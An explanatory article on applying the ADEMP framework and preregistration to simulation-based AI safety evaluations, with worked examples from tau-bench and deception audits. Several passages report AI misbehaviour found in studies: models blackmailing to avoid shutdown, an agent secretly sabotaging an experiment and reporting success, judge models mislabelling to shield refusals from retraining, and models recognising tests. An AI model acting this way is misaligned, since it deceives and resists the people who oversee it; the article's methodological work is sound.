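# Preregistering simulation-based AI safety evaluations with the ADEMP framework

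## Simulation studies in statistics and simulated tests of AI systems

A simulation study is a computer experiment that generates artificial data many times to learn how a method or system performs. Statisticians use such studies to check their own methods, for example whether an estimate is correct on average or whether a test detects effects that do not exist. AI developers and safety researchers do something similar when they put a chatbot or software agent through invented situations and count how often it misbehaves. Since 2019, many statisticians have planned their simulation studies under five headings, abbreviated ADEMP. Some also preregister them, which means depositing a time-stamped plan before the study's data exist or are seen. Both practices can be applied to AI safety testing, though how well they fit depends on what is being tested.

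### A small example

Psychologists often measure people before and after a treatment and compare them with an untreated group. An analyst can compare only the two groups' later scores (post score analysis), compare how much each group's scores changed (change score analysis), or fit a regression that predicts the later score from the earlier score and the group (analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA). Data from a real experiment cannot show which method is most likely to detect a real effect, because nobody knows the true size of the effect.

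Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, therefore simulate the people. In each run, a computer draws earlier and later scores from a normal distribution for 50 people in a control group and 50 in a treatment group. The researchers set the true effect of the treatment at 0, 0.2 or 0.5 standard deviations and the correlation between earlier and later scores at 0, 0.5 or 0.7, which makes nine conditions. They analyse the scores with each method and count an effect as detected if the p-value is 0.05 or less. They repeat this 10,000 times per condition, with new simulated people each time.

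The simulation measures the proportion of 10,000 runs in which each method finds an effect. When the true effect is zero, every such finding is a false alarm, and the proportion should be near 5%. When the true effect is not zero, the proportion is the method's power, and higher is better. All three methods had false alarm rates close to 5%. Change score analysis had the least power when scores were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.7, it had more power than post score analysis but less than ANCOVA.

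Statistical theory already predicts these results, so the example is easy to check but untypical. As *Replicability of simulation studies for the investigation of statistical methods* explains, researchers mostly simulate when the method or research question is too complex for a mathematical derivation. A single study can then have a lot of influence. A popular rule of thumb for logistic regression, one variable per ten events, comes from a simulation study cited more than 8,000 times. According to Siepe and colleagues, later work could not replicate that study.

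### The five elements of ADEMP

Morris, White and Crowther (2019) introduced ADEMP in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* because published simulation studies were hard to follow. They had reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*. In 64 of these, the main purpose was to estimate some quantity, but 13 of the 64 never stated which quantity. In eight articles, the reviewers could not tell what some of the performance measures were, and some measures had names that did not match their formulas. Morris and colleagues saw two main shortcomings in the field: unclear design, which ADEMP is meant to fix, and failure to report the uncertainty that comes from using a finite number of runs. Siepe and colleagues found similar problems in psychology a few years later. Of the 100 articles they reviewed, 20% left the estimand or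 other target unclear or unreported.

The *aims* are what the study should find out. In the example above, the aim is to find out which of three analyses has the most power without too many false alarms. A researcher may also aim to make a method fail, and can then reasonably use unrealistic data.

The *data-generating mechanism* is the full procedure that produces the data, including its random parts. In the example, it consists of the normal distribution, the group sizes and the nine conditions.

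The *estimand* is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, defined before any estimate is made. In the example it is the treatment effect, the expected difference between the groups' later scores. (Strictly, the treatment effect is the example's secondary estimand. Its main target is the hypothesis of no effect, and ADEMP has room for targets of that sort too.)

The *methods* are the procedures being compared, here the three analyses. The *performance measures* are numerical summaries of how well each method did, such as power, false-alarm rate or bias (the average estimate minus the true value).

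The choice of performance measure can determine whether a simulation study finds a method acceptable. In one example, Morris and colleagues simulated a randomised trial and analysed it with a survival model that made a false assumption about how patients' risk changes over time. The model's estimates fell short of the true effect by about a tenth. It would still have passed if judged only by its 95% confidence intervals, which contained the true value in 96% of the 1,600 runs. The intervals were too wide, and this offset the error in the estimates.

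*Tidy simulation* (2025), a short restatement of ADEMP, combines the estimand and the method under one heading. This does little harm in statistics, where the researcher usually sets the estimand's value in the data generator. It would be a mistake in tests of AI systems, because that value is usually unknown.

### Where preregistration came from

Preregistration took hold first in medicine. A company that runs several trials of a drug and publishes only the successful ones can make a useless drug look good, and readers can't know about the others unless someone keeps a list. In 1997, the US Congress passed the first federal law requiring such a list. The law covered certain trials of experimental drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, and the resulting registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened on February 29, 2000, according to its timeline, *History, Policies, and Laws*.

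Medical journals then gave registration much of its force. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would refuse to publish trials that had not been registered before they started. *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research* reported that month that the editors wanted to counter publication bias and selective reporting, which means publishing some results and not others depending on how they turned out. The rule applied in full to trials enrolling patients after July 1, 2005. A 2007 law required certain trials to submit summary results as well, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. In 2008 the World Medical Association added a requirement to register trials before recruiting the first patient to its Declaration of Helsinki, the main statement of ethics for medical research.

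Psychology adopted preregistration later, after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes the best-known case, a 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but found in only 36% of the repetitions. Suspicion fell mainly on the many defensible choices researchers make about which data to exclude, when to stop collecting and which outcome to analyse, rather than on outright fraud. A person who makes those choices while looking at the results can find significance almost anywhere. APS's *Preregistration Becoming the Norm in Psychological Science* credits the psychologist E. J. Wagenmakers and colleagues with the theoretical case for preregistration, in a 2012 article that called for purely confirmatory research. Preregistration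 is meant to separate tests of a hypothesis the researcher already held from hypotheses drawn from the data afterwards.

*Reducing bias, increasing transparency and calibrating confidence with preregistration* describes two functions of preregistration: encouraging researchers to make decisions without regard to the outcome, and letting others judge how much risk of bias remains. Readers can still judge that risk when a researcher departs from the plan, because they can compare the plan with the paper.

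Statisticians were late to apply these practices to their own experiments. Morris and colleagues recommended writing a detailed protocol before writing code, and Siepe and colleagues later turned ADEMP into a preregistration template, which the Center for Open Science (COS) now offers on its public registry. Vaccaro argues for preregistering experiments with AI agents too, where trying one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies.

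### Three kinds of simulated AI test

Some tests use a synthetic user, a language model instructed to play the person interacting with the tested system. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), one model receives a description of a person in crisis and writes that person's messages in a 20-turn conversation with a companion chatbot. A judge model, a language model that scores transcripts, then rates the risk in each user message on a five-step scale from none to an actual suicide attempt. It also flags harmful and protective behaviour in each of the chatbot's replies.

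Simulated users make it possible to test AI systems in more conversations than human role-players have time for. Other researchers have had psychologists play vulnerable users. *SimAI* (2026) instead ran 42 simulated users through long conversations with three commercial models to look for responses that might worsen a psychosis. The failures resembled those that the human role-players had found, but the study describes its results as behaviour towards simulated users, not towards patients.

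Other tests give an agent an artificial environment to act in. Agents can make bookings, delete data, send messages and make payments, so their mistakes could harm customers if they were tested on real accounts. In τ-bench, for instance, the agent serves the customers of an invented shop or airline, and a program can check afterwards whether it left the database in the right state.

The simplest kind of test gives a model the same prompt many times. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that draws a safe answer once may draw a harmful one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of a harmful answer to a given query. Under repeated sampling, models gave harmful answers to many queries even though nobody had tried to trick them. A model that fails once in 1,000 tries will get through 100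 tries without a failure about 90% of the time. Much lower failure rates can still matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion people running agents at once, even a one-in-a-billion failure would produce many failures.

### What the researcher knows beforehand

In the psychology example, the researchers set the treatment effect themselves, so they could subtract it from each estimate to get the error. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* compares simulation to laboratory work on cells or animals, where the scientist controls the important factors and can "know the truth" in a way that is not possible in studies of patients or real datasets.

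Researchers choose the situations in a simulated test of a chatbot, but they don't set its failure rate. If a companion chatbot fails in 12 of 100 simulated crises, they have an estimate of 12% but no known true value to compare it with.

Statisticians, like people who test AI systems, run simulations to learn something they don't yet know, such as a method's power. But statisticians know the right answer for every run. Some AI tests also have a right answer, such as the correct final state of an airline database. A simulated conversation with a suicidal person doesn't, so a judge model scores it using a scoring guide, and either the model or the guide may be wrong.

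A statistician can apply every method to the same simulated dataset, but a synthetic user reacts to what the tested system has just written, so two systems never face the same conversation for long. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses the same simulator model, prompts and settings for all the systems it tests, and the conversations still diverge. A plan written in advance can therefore fix the procedure that generates the conversations, but not the conversations themselves.

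It helps to distinguish two cases. In case (a), researchers test an AI system in simulated situations, as in all the tests described so far. In case (b), they test an evaluation method, such as a formula for estimating rare failures or a judge model, and they already know the correct answer because they set it themselves or measured it exhaustively.

Suppose a model gives a particular bad output about once in 1,000 tries. Researchers sample it ten million times, see roughly 10,000 bad outputs, and can estimate the rate to within a percent or two of its true value. They can then test an estimator that uses far fewer samples by running it many times and measuring how far its estimates fall from that rate. To test a judge model, they could write 200 transcripts, put a specific violation into 40 of them, and count how many of the 40 the judge finds and how many of the other 160 it wrongly flags.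 *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) shares this purpose, since it tests estimators of improbable outputs rather than the safety of any one model.

| ADEMP element | Case (a): an AI system is under test | Case (b): an evaluation method is under test |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Learn how often, or in what circumstances, the system fails | Learn how accurately the method measures failure |
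| Data-generating mechanism | The scenarios, the synthetic user or environment, and every random setting that shapes a run | Repeated draws from a model with a failure rate the researchers know, or transcripts with planted failures |
| Estimand | The system's probability of failure over the stated scenarios, which nobody knows | The same kind of probability, or the correct label of each transcript, which the researchers know |
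| Methods | The AI systems, each with its scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory or several steps) | The estimators or judge models |
| Performance measures | The observed failure rate, with its uncertainty | Bias and coverage for an estimator; missed failures and false alarms for a judge |

Case (b) is an ordinary simulation study in which a language model generates the data instead of a normal distribution, and ADEMP applies to it as written. Case (a) requires some adaptation. The AI system is treated as the method, and the failure rate has to serve as both estimand and performance measure. Researchers can't compute bias because there is no true value to subtract. Most safety evaluations are case (a), so they lack the comparison with a true value that makes statistical simulation so convincing. Case (b) also has limits. Exhaustive sampling only works for failures that are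 common enough to sample, and a violation that someone deliberately wrote into a transcript may be easier to spot than one that arose by itself.

Some tests start as case (a), but the truth becomes known later. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that uses an unreleased model to replay past conversations and counts the misbehaviour. OpenAI has used it to analyse about 1.3 million de-identified conversations, tracking 20 categories of undesired behaviour. Before release, there is nothing to check the estimate against. After release, the company can test the forecasting method by measuring the rate in real use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers locked in their forecasts before they could look at usage data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Where a category's rate changed by a factor of at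 least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. However, the same measurement is used on the simulated and the real conversations, so any type of failure it overlooks will be missing from both.

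## Aims, estimands and the thing under test

OpenAI's researchers could check their forecasts against real use because they had decided in advance which rates to forecast. A safety test needs to define its target rate just as precisely, even when nobody will ever learn the true value, because "how often does it fail?" can have several correct answers.

The aim is a question, the estimand is the exact quantity that would answer it, and the method is the thing under test. Suppose a company worries that its customer-service agent deletes records without permission. The aim is to find out whether this happens often enough to matter. The estimand might be the probability that the agent deletes a record nobody asked it to delete, averaged over a stated set of customer requests. The method is the agent, including its model, instructions and tools.

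Statisticians sometimes compare methods that don't share an estimand. Morris and colleagues give the example of a randomised trial with a yes-or-no outcome, analysed with or without adjusting for a patient characteristic. Both analyses use logistic regression to estimate a log odds ratio for the treatment, but the true values differ. A simulation that compares both estimates with a single true value will therefore make a sound analysis look biased. Researchers can convert one quantity into the other before comparing, or restrict the comparison to the hypothesis of no effect, which means the same thing in both analyses.

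Every AI system has its own failure rate, so the definition of the estimand has to specify the system. A treatment effect, by contrast, stays the same whichever analysis the statistician uses.

### Four claims and what a search does to them

A safety evaluation may support the claim that a behaviour can occur, that it occurs at a given rate, that system A does it less often than system B, or that its rate is below a stated limit. Researchers often try many scenarios before reporting one, which affects these claims very differently.

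One genuine instance proves that a behaviour can occur, however long it took to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful rate, because Claude did not review about 98% of the transcripts.

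The instance has to be genuine. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses a famous report that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and pretended to be blind. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, and the prompts are not public. Longer searches also turn up more false instances. A judge model that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless transcripts will flag about 100 in 100,000, so a person has to read the flagged transcripts.

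Rates are much easier to distort. Suppose a model fails in 5% of runs in each of 50 scenarios, and researchers run every scenario 20 times. The worst-looking scenario will more likely than not show at least four failures, or 20%, and about 18 scenarios will show none. A critic could publish the worst result and a developer could publish one with no failures, both using real data. Fresh runs of the chosen scenario would bring either figure back towards 5%. But if the model truly failed 20% of the time in the chosen scenario and 1% in the others, fresh runs would still give about 20%, which is right for that scenario but far too high for the set.

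Comparisons between systems are biased when researchers search for failures mainly in one of them. If researchers revise a scenario until system A fails and then give it to system B, A will usually look worse, even if they would have found just as many failures in B with the same effort.

Repeated testing is the danger when an evaluation checks a failure rate against a limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a system passes if it fails in fewer than five of 100 runs. A system with a true failure rate of 8% will pass about 9% of the time. A developer who quietly runs this test eight times on the same system has a better than even chance of getting at least one pass to report.

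### What the estimand has to specify

According to *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, the clinical trial guideline ICH E9(R1) requires every estimand to specify five things: the population, the treatment, the outcome variable, a population-level summary, and the handling of "intercurrent events". Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and complicate the outcome, such as a patient stopping the drug. Each of the five has a counterpart in an AI test.

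The population is the set of situations the result should describe. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) define it for an audit of deception in conversations with a synthetic user. They crossed six kinds of deceptive behaviour with four kinds of interaction, such as a user who starts from a false premise, and wrote five scenarios for each combination, 120 in all. Their population is the distribution of transcripts that the scenarios, the synthetic user and the tested system produce together, and their estimand is the expected share of those transcripts that comply with the rules. Changing the synthetic user therefore changes the population. When GPT-5.5 replaced Grok 4.3 in that role, the tested system's measured compliance rose from 82% to above 90%.

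Researchers can also define the population narrowly. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, estimates the performance of one fully specified system on a locked set of tasks. Its designers generated the tasks and state that a score does not support claims about real-world business tasks.

In these evaluations, the treatment is the system configuration. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, lists its parts as the base model, scaffold, tools, permitted actions, prompts, stopping rule, scoring mechanism and budget. A claim about the model alone requires a larger design that tests each model in several scaffolds and each scaffold with several models.

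The outcome is the behaviour counted, and the count can depend on which judge model labels the transcripts. Fogliato and colleagues had three judge models score the same 120 transcripts of GPT-5.5. The judges labelled 80%, 82% and 95% of them compliant. The first two, despite their similar totals, gave different labels to 26 of the transcripts.

Whether compliance rates of 80% and 95% from two judges contradict each other depends on the estimand. Both can be right if the estimand is "compliance as this judge labels it", but at least one is wrong if it is compliance with a written definition of deception. Readers of a safety report almost always want the second, so a plan should define the behaviour without reference to the judge and treat the judge's labels as measurements that can be wrong.

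Intercurrent events in an AI test include crashes, exhausted budgets and chatbots that end the conversation early. When 12 of 100 runs fail and another 20 crash, the failure rate is 12% if we count the crashes as safe and 15% if we exclude them. Fogliato and colleagues exclude any transcript to which none of their scoring criteria applies. This choice is reasonable, but it could change the result a lot in a test with many such transcripts.

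### One set of transcripts, several numbers

The remaining part of the estimand is the summary across runs and scenarios. Suppose researchers run two systems ten times in each of ten scenarios. System A fails eight times in one scenario, once in each of four others, and never in the remaining five. System B fails every time in two scenarios and never in the other eight.

| Summary of the same 100 runs | System A | System B |
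|---|---|---|
| Failures per run | 12% | 20% |
| Scenarios with at least one failure in ten runs | 50% | 20% |
| Failure rate in the worst scenario | 80% | 100% |

A is safer by the first measure and B by the second. Failures per run is the natural choice for a company if each customer meets one of these situations once and the situations are about equally common. The share of scenarios with any failure matters more if an attacker can retry until something goes wrong. More runs would probably expose failures in more of A's scenarios, so "in ten runs" is part of the estimand. Huang finds that the number of attempts has a large effect on τ²-bench, a customer-service test for agents, where counting success in at least one of four attempts, instead of on a single attempt, raises scores by 17.7 to 20.4 percentage points.

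Weighting every scenario equally is also a choice. If the scenario in which A fails eight times makes up 1% of real use, and the other nine share the rest equally, A's failure rate falls from 12% to about 5%.

### The blackmail study

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025, is probably the best-known study of this type. Models from several developers played AI assistants inside fictional companies. In the most famous scenario, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an employee whose affair it had discovered in an email. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

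That figure is the blackmail rate in a scenario the researchers built to make blackmail likely. Summerfield and colleagues cite the study's supplementary material, where the researchers acknowledge that the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result is good evidence that the models can produce blackmail in such a setting, but it doesn't estimate how often they would do so in real workplaces.

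Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute go further, comparing research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts relied on impressive anecdotes until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with the chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the blackmail scenario reveals little about a model's propensity (its tendency to do something, as opposed to its ability). They suspect that some of the alarm comes from the cover story. A model that has to recommend one dessert, but learns that another is better, may waver between the two just as a model wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, yet nobody would consider the dessert case an existential risk. They want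 control conditions that could distinguish between such explanations.

They also anticipate some objections. One is that anecdotes are good enough for worst-case thinking. They respond that a single episode may be random variation, and only repetition can show a pattern. That seems right about rates, though one genuine episode still proves that the behavior is possible. Another objection is that the ability to scheme is dangerous whatever the propensity. They respond that a model that is able to scheme but fully compliant is a lesser risk, because people can tell it what to do. This is less convincing for agents, because a company doesn't write every email its agent will read, and an accident or an attacker might create the pressure that the researchers had to invent.

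A year later, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) explained much more explicitly how they had found their scenarios. They thought up situations, ran them with an automated auditing tool, and revised them in search of striking failures. They then ran each finished scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on an experiment it had objected to. In 11 of 20 runs it secretly interfered with the experiment, for instance by replacing a key file with zeros and then reporting success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did.

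Lynch and colleagues warn against concluding that Gemini is the worst of the twelve, because they had developed the scenario largely against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Small revisions to a scenario also affected the results. In one about leaking confidential information, Opus 4.5 leaked nothing in 20 runs, but earlier versions of the scenario with a more active human go-between had produced higher rates of leaking. Lynch and colleagues call the failures they observed early warning signs, not real-world incidents. They write that how far a transcript should change anyone's view of deployment depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise there and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

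The selection is less of a problem for one of their experiments. Judge models read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, and had to label whether it had complied. When the prompt said that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls. When the prompt said this about the other label instead, Opus gave the wrong label in 3%. The researchers had picked transcripts on subjects Claude models tend to treat as morally important, which may have exaggerated the effect. But both conditions used the same transcripts, so that choice alone can't explain the difference.

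Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original blackmail test. This result is hard to interpret because the models may recognize that they are being tested. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it left the full results out of its report because the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment on the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

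Training can also lower the blackmail rate without making the model safer elsewhere. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the test cut blackmail significantly but did not improve results on a separate alignment assessment. It now prefers training material that is quite unlike the test. A rate of zero on the old scenarios therefore applies only to a narrow population of situations, which developers have been able to prepare for since 2025.

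### Goals, objectives and release decisions

A precise estimand can still be the wrong one for the decision at hand. Carro, Burnell and colleagues therefore separate project goals from technical objectives in *PREP-Eval*, their protocol for planning and preregistering AI evaluations. The goals cover the reason for the evaluation, the uncertainty it should resolve and what would count as success. The technical objectives cover which system to test, which metrics to use and how precise the estimates must be. They note that many evaluations start with what to measure and never state the purpose, which can bias everything that follows.

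In the face-recognition example, the goal is to determine whether a new technique is significantly better than the existing one, significantly worse, or no different. The objectives list five measures, including sensitivity and specificity, along with the protected groups and the conditions, such as lighting and movement, under which to compare the systems. With so many comparisons, the new technique will probably do better on some and worse on others. It might be more accurate overall but less accurate for one ethnic group, and neither the goal nor the objectives determine whether to adopt it in that case.

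A developer who uses a test to decide whether to release a system needs a decision rule. PREP-Eval does not cover in detail how results should decide deployment, because this depends heavily on context. A 1% error rate may be fine for an image classifier and catastrophic for a self-driving car. That is a fair reason for a general protocol to leave the rule open, but the developer still has to set one. Suppose the limit is a 5% failure rate, and the system fails in 3 of 100 runs. The system passes the test if only the observed rate must be below the limit, but not if the whole 95% confidence interval must be, because the interval reaches about 8.5%. Both rules are defensible, so a developer who picks one after seeing the result can release the system or hold it back at will. The aim should therefore specify the limit, how uncertainty is treated and what happens after a failed test, including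 whether the developer may simply run it again.

Comparisons also need a rule for declaring a winner. Huang declares one only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero and the difference is at least two percentage points. Among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding agents, only 5 of the 45 pairs had a clear winner by this rule. In 39 pairs the difference was too small or too uncertain, and in the remaining pair the result depended on the weight given to each group of tasks.

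Fogliato and colleagues add that a gap should probably not decide a release if a reasonable change in the measurement could produce one just as large. In their deception audit, three judges scored Claude Opus 4.7 as 64%, 97% and 99% compliant on the same transcripts. With a release threshold of 90%, the developer's choice of judge would have determined whether the model was released.

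## Data-generating mechanisms: scenarios, synthetic users and environments

A judge model can only score the transcripts that a test produces, and those depend on the situations, the synthetic user, the tools and the settings of every model involved. Together these make up the data-generating mechanism. According to Morris and colleagues, statisticians usually spend more time on it than on any other element of ADEMP. A language model is harder to specify than a normal distribution, so people who plan AI tests have even more to decide.

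### How statisticians specify simulated data

Most statisticians draw their data from a parametric model, a formula whose values they set. The simulated people in the psychology example came from one. The alternative is to resample a real dataset. The computer picks people from it at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw, until it has a new dataset. Of the 100 studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed, 97 used a parametric model and three resampled. Researchers can use a parametric model to try many situations, including very unrealistic ones, whereas resampling typically gives them only one that resembles something that happened. Siepe and colleagues also describe a mixture called plasmode simulation, in which researchers keep a real dataset and alter part of it, for instance by adding errors to see how much harm the errors do.

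Resampling real data can accidentally build an effect into a simulation that is meant to have none. Suppose a drug does nothing, but the treated patients in a trial happened to do slightly better. A statistician who resamples that trial to study a drug with no effect will simulate a drug with a small benefit, because the chance difference between the original patients becomes the true difference in the simulated population.

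Researchers then decide which factors to vary, such as the sample size or the true effect, and how to combine them. With eight values of one factor and five of another, a fully factorial design runs all 40 combinations. Changing one factor at a time from a base case takes only 12, but it can miss interactions: a method may work with small samples and with strong correlations, yet fail when both occur together. Morris and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't run all 40 use the 12 results to predict what will happen at a distant combination, run that one too, and investigate further if the prediction fails. Some combinations make no sense. As Siepe and colleagues point out, it doesn't matter how data go missing in a condition where none are missing. *Tidy simulation* counts the varied factors among the most important things to show a reader, usually in a table, although the ADEMP acronym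 doesn't include them.

Readers also need to know why the researchers chose each value. Of the 97 parametric studies, 91 reported their values, but 69 had not based them on any data. By contrast, one study of meta-analysis methods took its values from 14,886 real meta-analyses. Invented values are most problematic when a study compares methods, because researchers may choose conditions that suit the method they prefer, perhaps without noticing.

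### What an AI test has to specify

AI tests can also use invented or real material. Writing scenarios and having a synthetic user act them out is something like parametric simulation. OpenAI's replay of past conversations is closer to resampling, and the test will omit any situation that doesn't appear in the sampled conversations. A company could run the equivalent of a plasmode simulation by copying its customer database and planting a record that the agent must not open.

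A plan should state where its *scenarios* come from and which factors they cross. The deception audit by Fogliato and colleagues uses a full factorial design, which covers every combination of its two factors. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) suggests another factor to vary, which is whether users ask for something harmful, such as instructions for hurting themselves, or something harmless that could still lead to harm, such as the right dose of a drug. A model that refuses too readily may do well on the harmful requests and badly on the harmless ones, so the mix of requests can change the overall failure rate.

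For the *synthetic user*, the plan needs to specify the exact model, its full instructions and what information it can see. Specifying these doesn't make the user realistic, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers were more cooperative than real people. For the *environment*, the plan should state the starting contents of any database, whether it resets after each run, and whether the tools are working programs or a language model generating plausible results. The *scaffold* is part of the system under test, but the plan has to fix it too, because the same model can behave differently in another scaffold.

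Models also have settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words. At zero, the model picks the most likely word each time, and higher values make it choose unlikely words more often. Some models also let researchers set how long they reason before answering. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, a tool for building behaviour tests, asked models to pick the best of several options, one of which was supposedly the model's own work. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured its own option less often when it reasoned for longer. Favouritism also tended to fall when the conversation lasted more than one turn, because the model could take back a biased first answer. If a plan leaves out the reasoning setting or the turn limit, researchers can run several versions and keep the one they like.

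Vaccaro asks researchers to register exact model versions (e.g. gpt-4-0125-preview rather than "GPT-4") and limits on tokens, time and retries. Vaccaro also asks them to register every prompt word for word, because small changes in wording or formatting can change how a model behaves.

### One τ-bench episode

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a test episode set in an invented shop with a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A language model plays a customer called Mei Davis. According to its instructions, she is in debt, sad and very brief, and she wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts.

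1. The synthetic user writes an opening message. The agent has not seen the user's instructions. It has only the shop's policy and 15 tools, which are ordinary computer functions.
2. The agent has to find out who the customer is. It can search by name and postcode and then read her order.
3. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent can't do everything she wants. It has to work out that returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, and tell her both amounts.
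4. Once she agrees, the agent should call the return tool with the right order, item and credit card. The tool changes the database. The synthetic user sees the agent's messages but not its use of the tools.
5. The episode ends when the synthetic user sends a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions.
6. A program checks whether the database is exactly as it should be and whether the agent's messages contain both amounts. The agent scores 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise.

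| Part of the episode | Setting | What varies between runs | What researchers could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database and tools | The same starting database, and tools that always respond the same way to the same call | Nothing, until the agent acts | Products, prices, available tools |
| Customer's instructions | One fixed text | Nothing | Her wishes, mood and level of detail |
| Synthetic user | gpt-4-0613 at temperature 1 | The wording of every message | The model, its temperature |
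| Shop policy | One fixed document | Nothing | Stricter, looser or vaguer rules |
| Agent | The tested model at temperature 0 | Its messages and actions, mainly because the user's messages differ | Scaffold, temperature, reasoning |
| Limit | 30 agent actions | How many the agent uses | A higher or lower limit |
| Scoring | The correct final database and two amounts | Nothing | A further check that the customer agreed |

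The last row matters for safety because the policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before making a return. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that skips this step can still score 1, because the program checks only the final database and the amounts. Even if a plan specifies this episode completely, the evaluation could fail to detect an agent that spends people's money without asking.

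Changing one component can have very different effects in different sets of scenarios, so testing it in only one set can make it seem unimportant. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's success rate in the shop fell from 61% to 57%, because common sense was usually enough. In a second set, about an airline with less obvious rules, it fell from 33% to 11%.

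Yao and colleagues drafted the customer's instructions, ran them with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, and revised them until they were sure that only one outcome was correct. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates. They note that using a single agent for these pilot runs may have introduced some bias. When they later read 40 failed episodes by GPT-4o, they attributed four to typos or ambiguity in the instructions and corrected them. Such corrections are sensible, but reading only the failures tends to raise scores, because it misses mistakes that let an agent pass wrongly. A plan can therefore require someone to read a sample of successes too.

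*MUA-RL* (2025) reports that in one part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the synthetic user can use tools too, like a customer on a call to technical support. Random variation in the synthetic user's behaviour can then change the database directly, as well as the conversation.

### Fixing a distribution instead of a conversation

A statistician can store the random number generator's state at the start of each run and use it later to reproduce the dataset. This rarely works for a conversation between two models hosted on a provider's computers.

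A plan can still fix the rule that produces the user's messages. In τ-bench, the probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of each user message, given the customer's instructions and the conversation so far, and each agent action, given everything the agent has seen. The tools add no randomness. Researchers fix the user's probabilities by fixing the simulated user's model, instructions and temperature, and they test the agent's probabilities.

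Researchers who need identical inputs can write the user's messages in advance, and Bloom has an option for this. Scripts work well for single questions, but in longer conversations they soon stop fitting the agent's replies. For example, a scripted Mei Davis might thank the agent for an offer it never made.

It is also safest to keep all conversations in which the synthetic user forgot part of its instructions. Morris and colleagues warn against a similar kind of interference in statistics. If a researcher wants one variable to explain 30% of the variation in another, the simulated datasets will scatter around 30%. Adjusting each one to show exactly 30% distorts other statistics. Discarding conversations can do more damage, because the agent may have caused the problem. If an agent is so confusing that customers drop half their request, throwing out those conversations makes the agent look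 better than it is. If the plan allows exclusions, it should also require the results with nothing excluded.

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. Vaccaro warns that behaviour may shift even under a fixed version identifier, and recommends recording the access date and keeping all inputs and outputs. If the judge model changes, researchers can score the stored transcripts again with another judge, but if the synthetic user changes, they have to run the conversations again. If the synthetic user changes between the tests of system A and system B, researchers may mistake the change for a difference between the systems. Alternating between A and B throughout the study makes this much less likely. Sending the same few prompts to every model each day may also reveal changes.

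Models with downloadable weights avoid the problem. Researchers can keep the weights file and register its hash, a short code that changes if the file does.

### Petri and Bloom

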